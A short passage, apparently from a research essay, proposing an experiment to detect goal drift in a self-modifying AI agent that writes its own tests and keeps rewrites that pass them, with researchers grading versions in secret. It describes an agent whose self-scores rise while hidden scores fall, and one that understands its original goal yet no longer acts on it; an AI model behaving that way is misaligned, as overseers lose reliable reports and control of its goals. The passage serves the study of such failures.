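Earlier and planned tests don't fill this gap. In the 2024 card-game experiments, models answered questions about their preferences but couldn't rewrite anything. In Goertzel's planned tests, the experimenters would decide whether a damaged goal had recovered.

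A more direct experiment would let an agent write its own tests and keep whichever rewrites of itself passed them. Researchers would secretly grade every version but never use those grades to decide which to keep. If the agent's own scores kept rising while the secret ones fell, its standards would have drifted. The researchers could then show the agent pairs of outcomes and ask which one better fits its original goal. If it chose correctly but still worked towards the other outcome, it would still understand the goal but no longer act on it.
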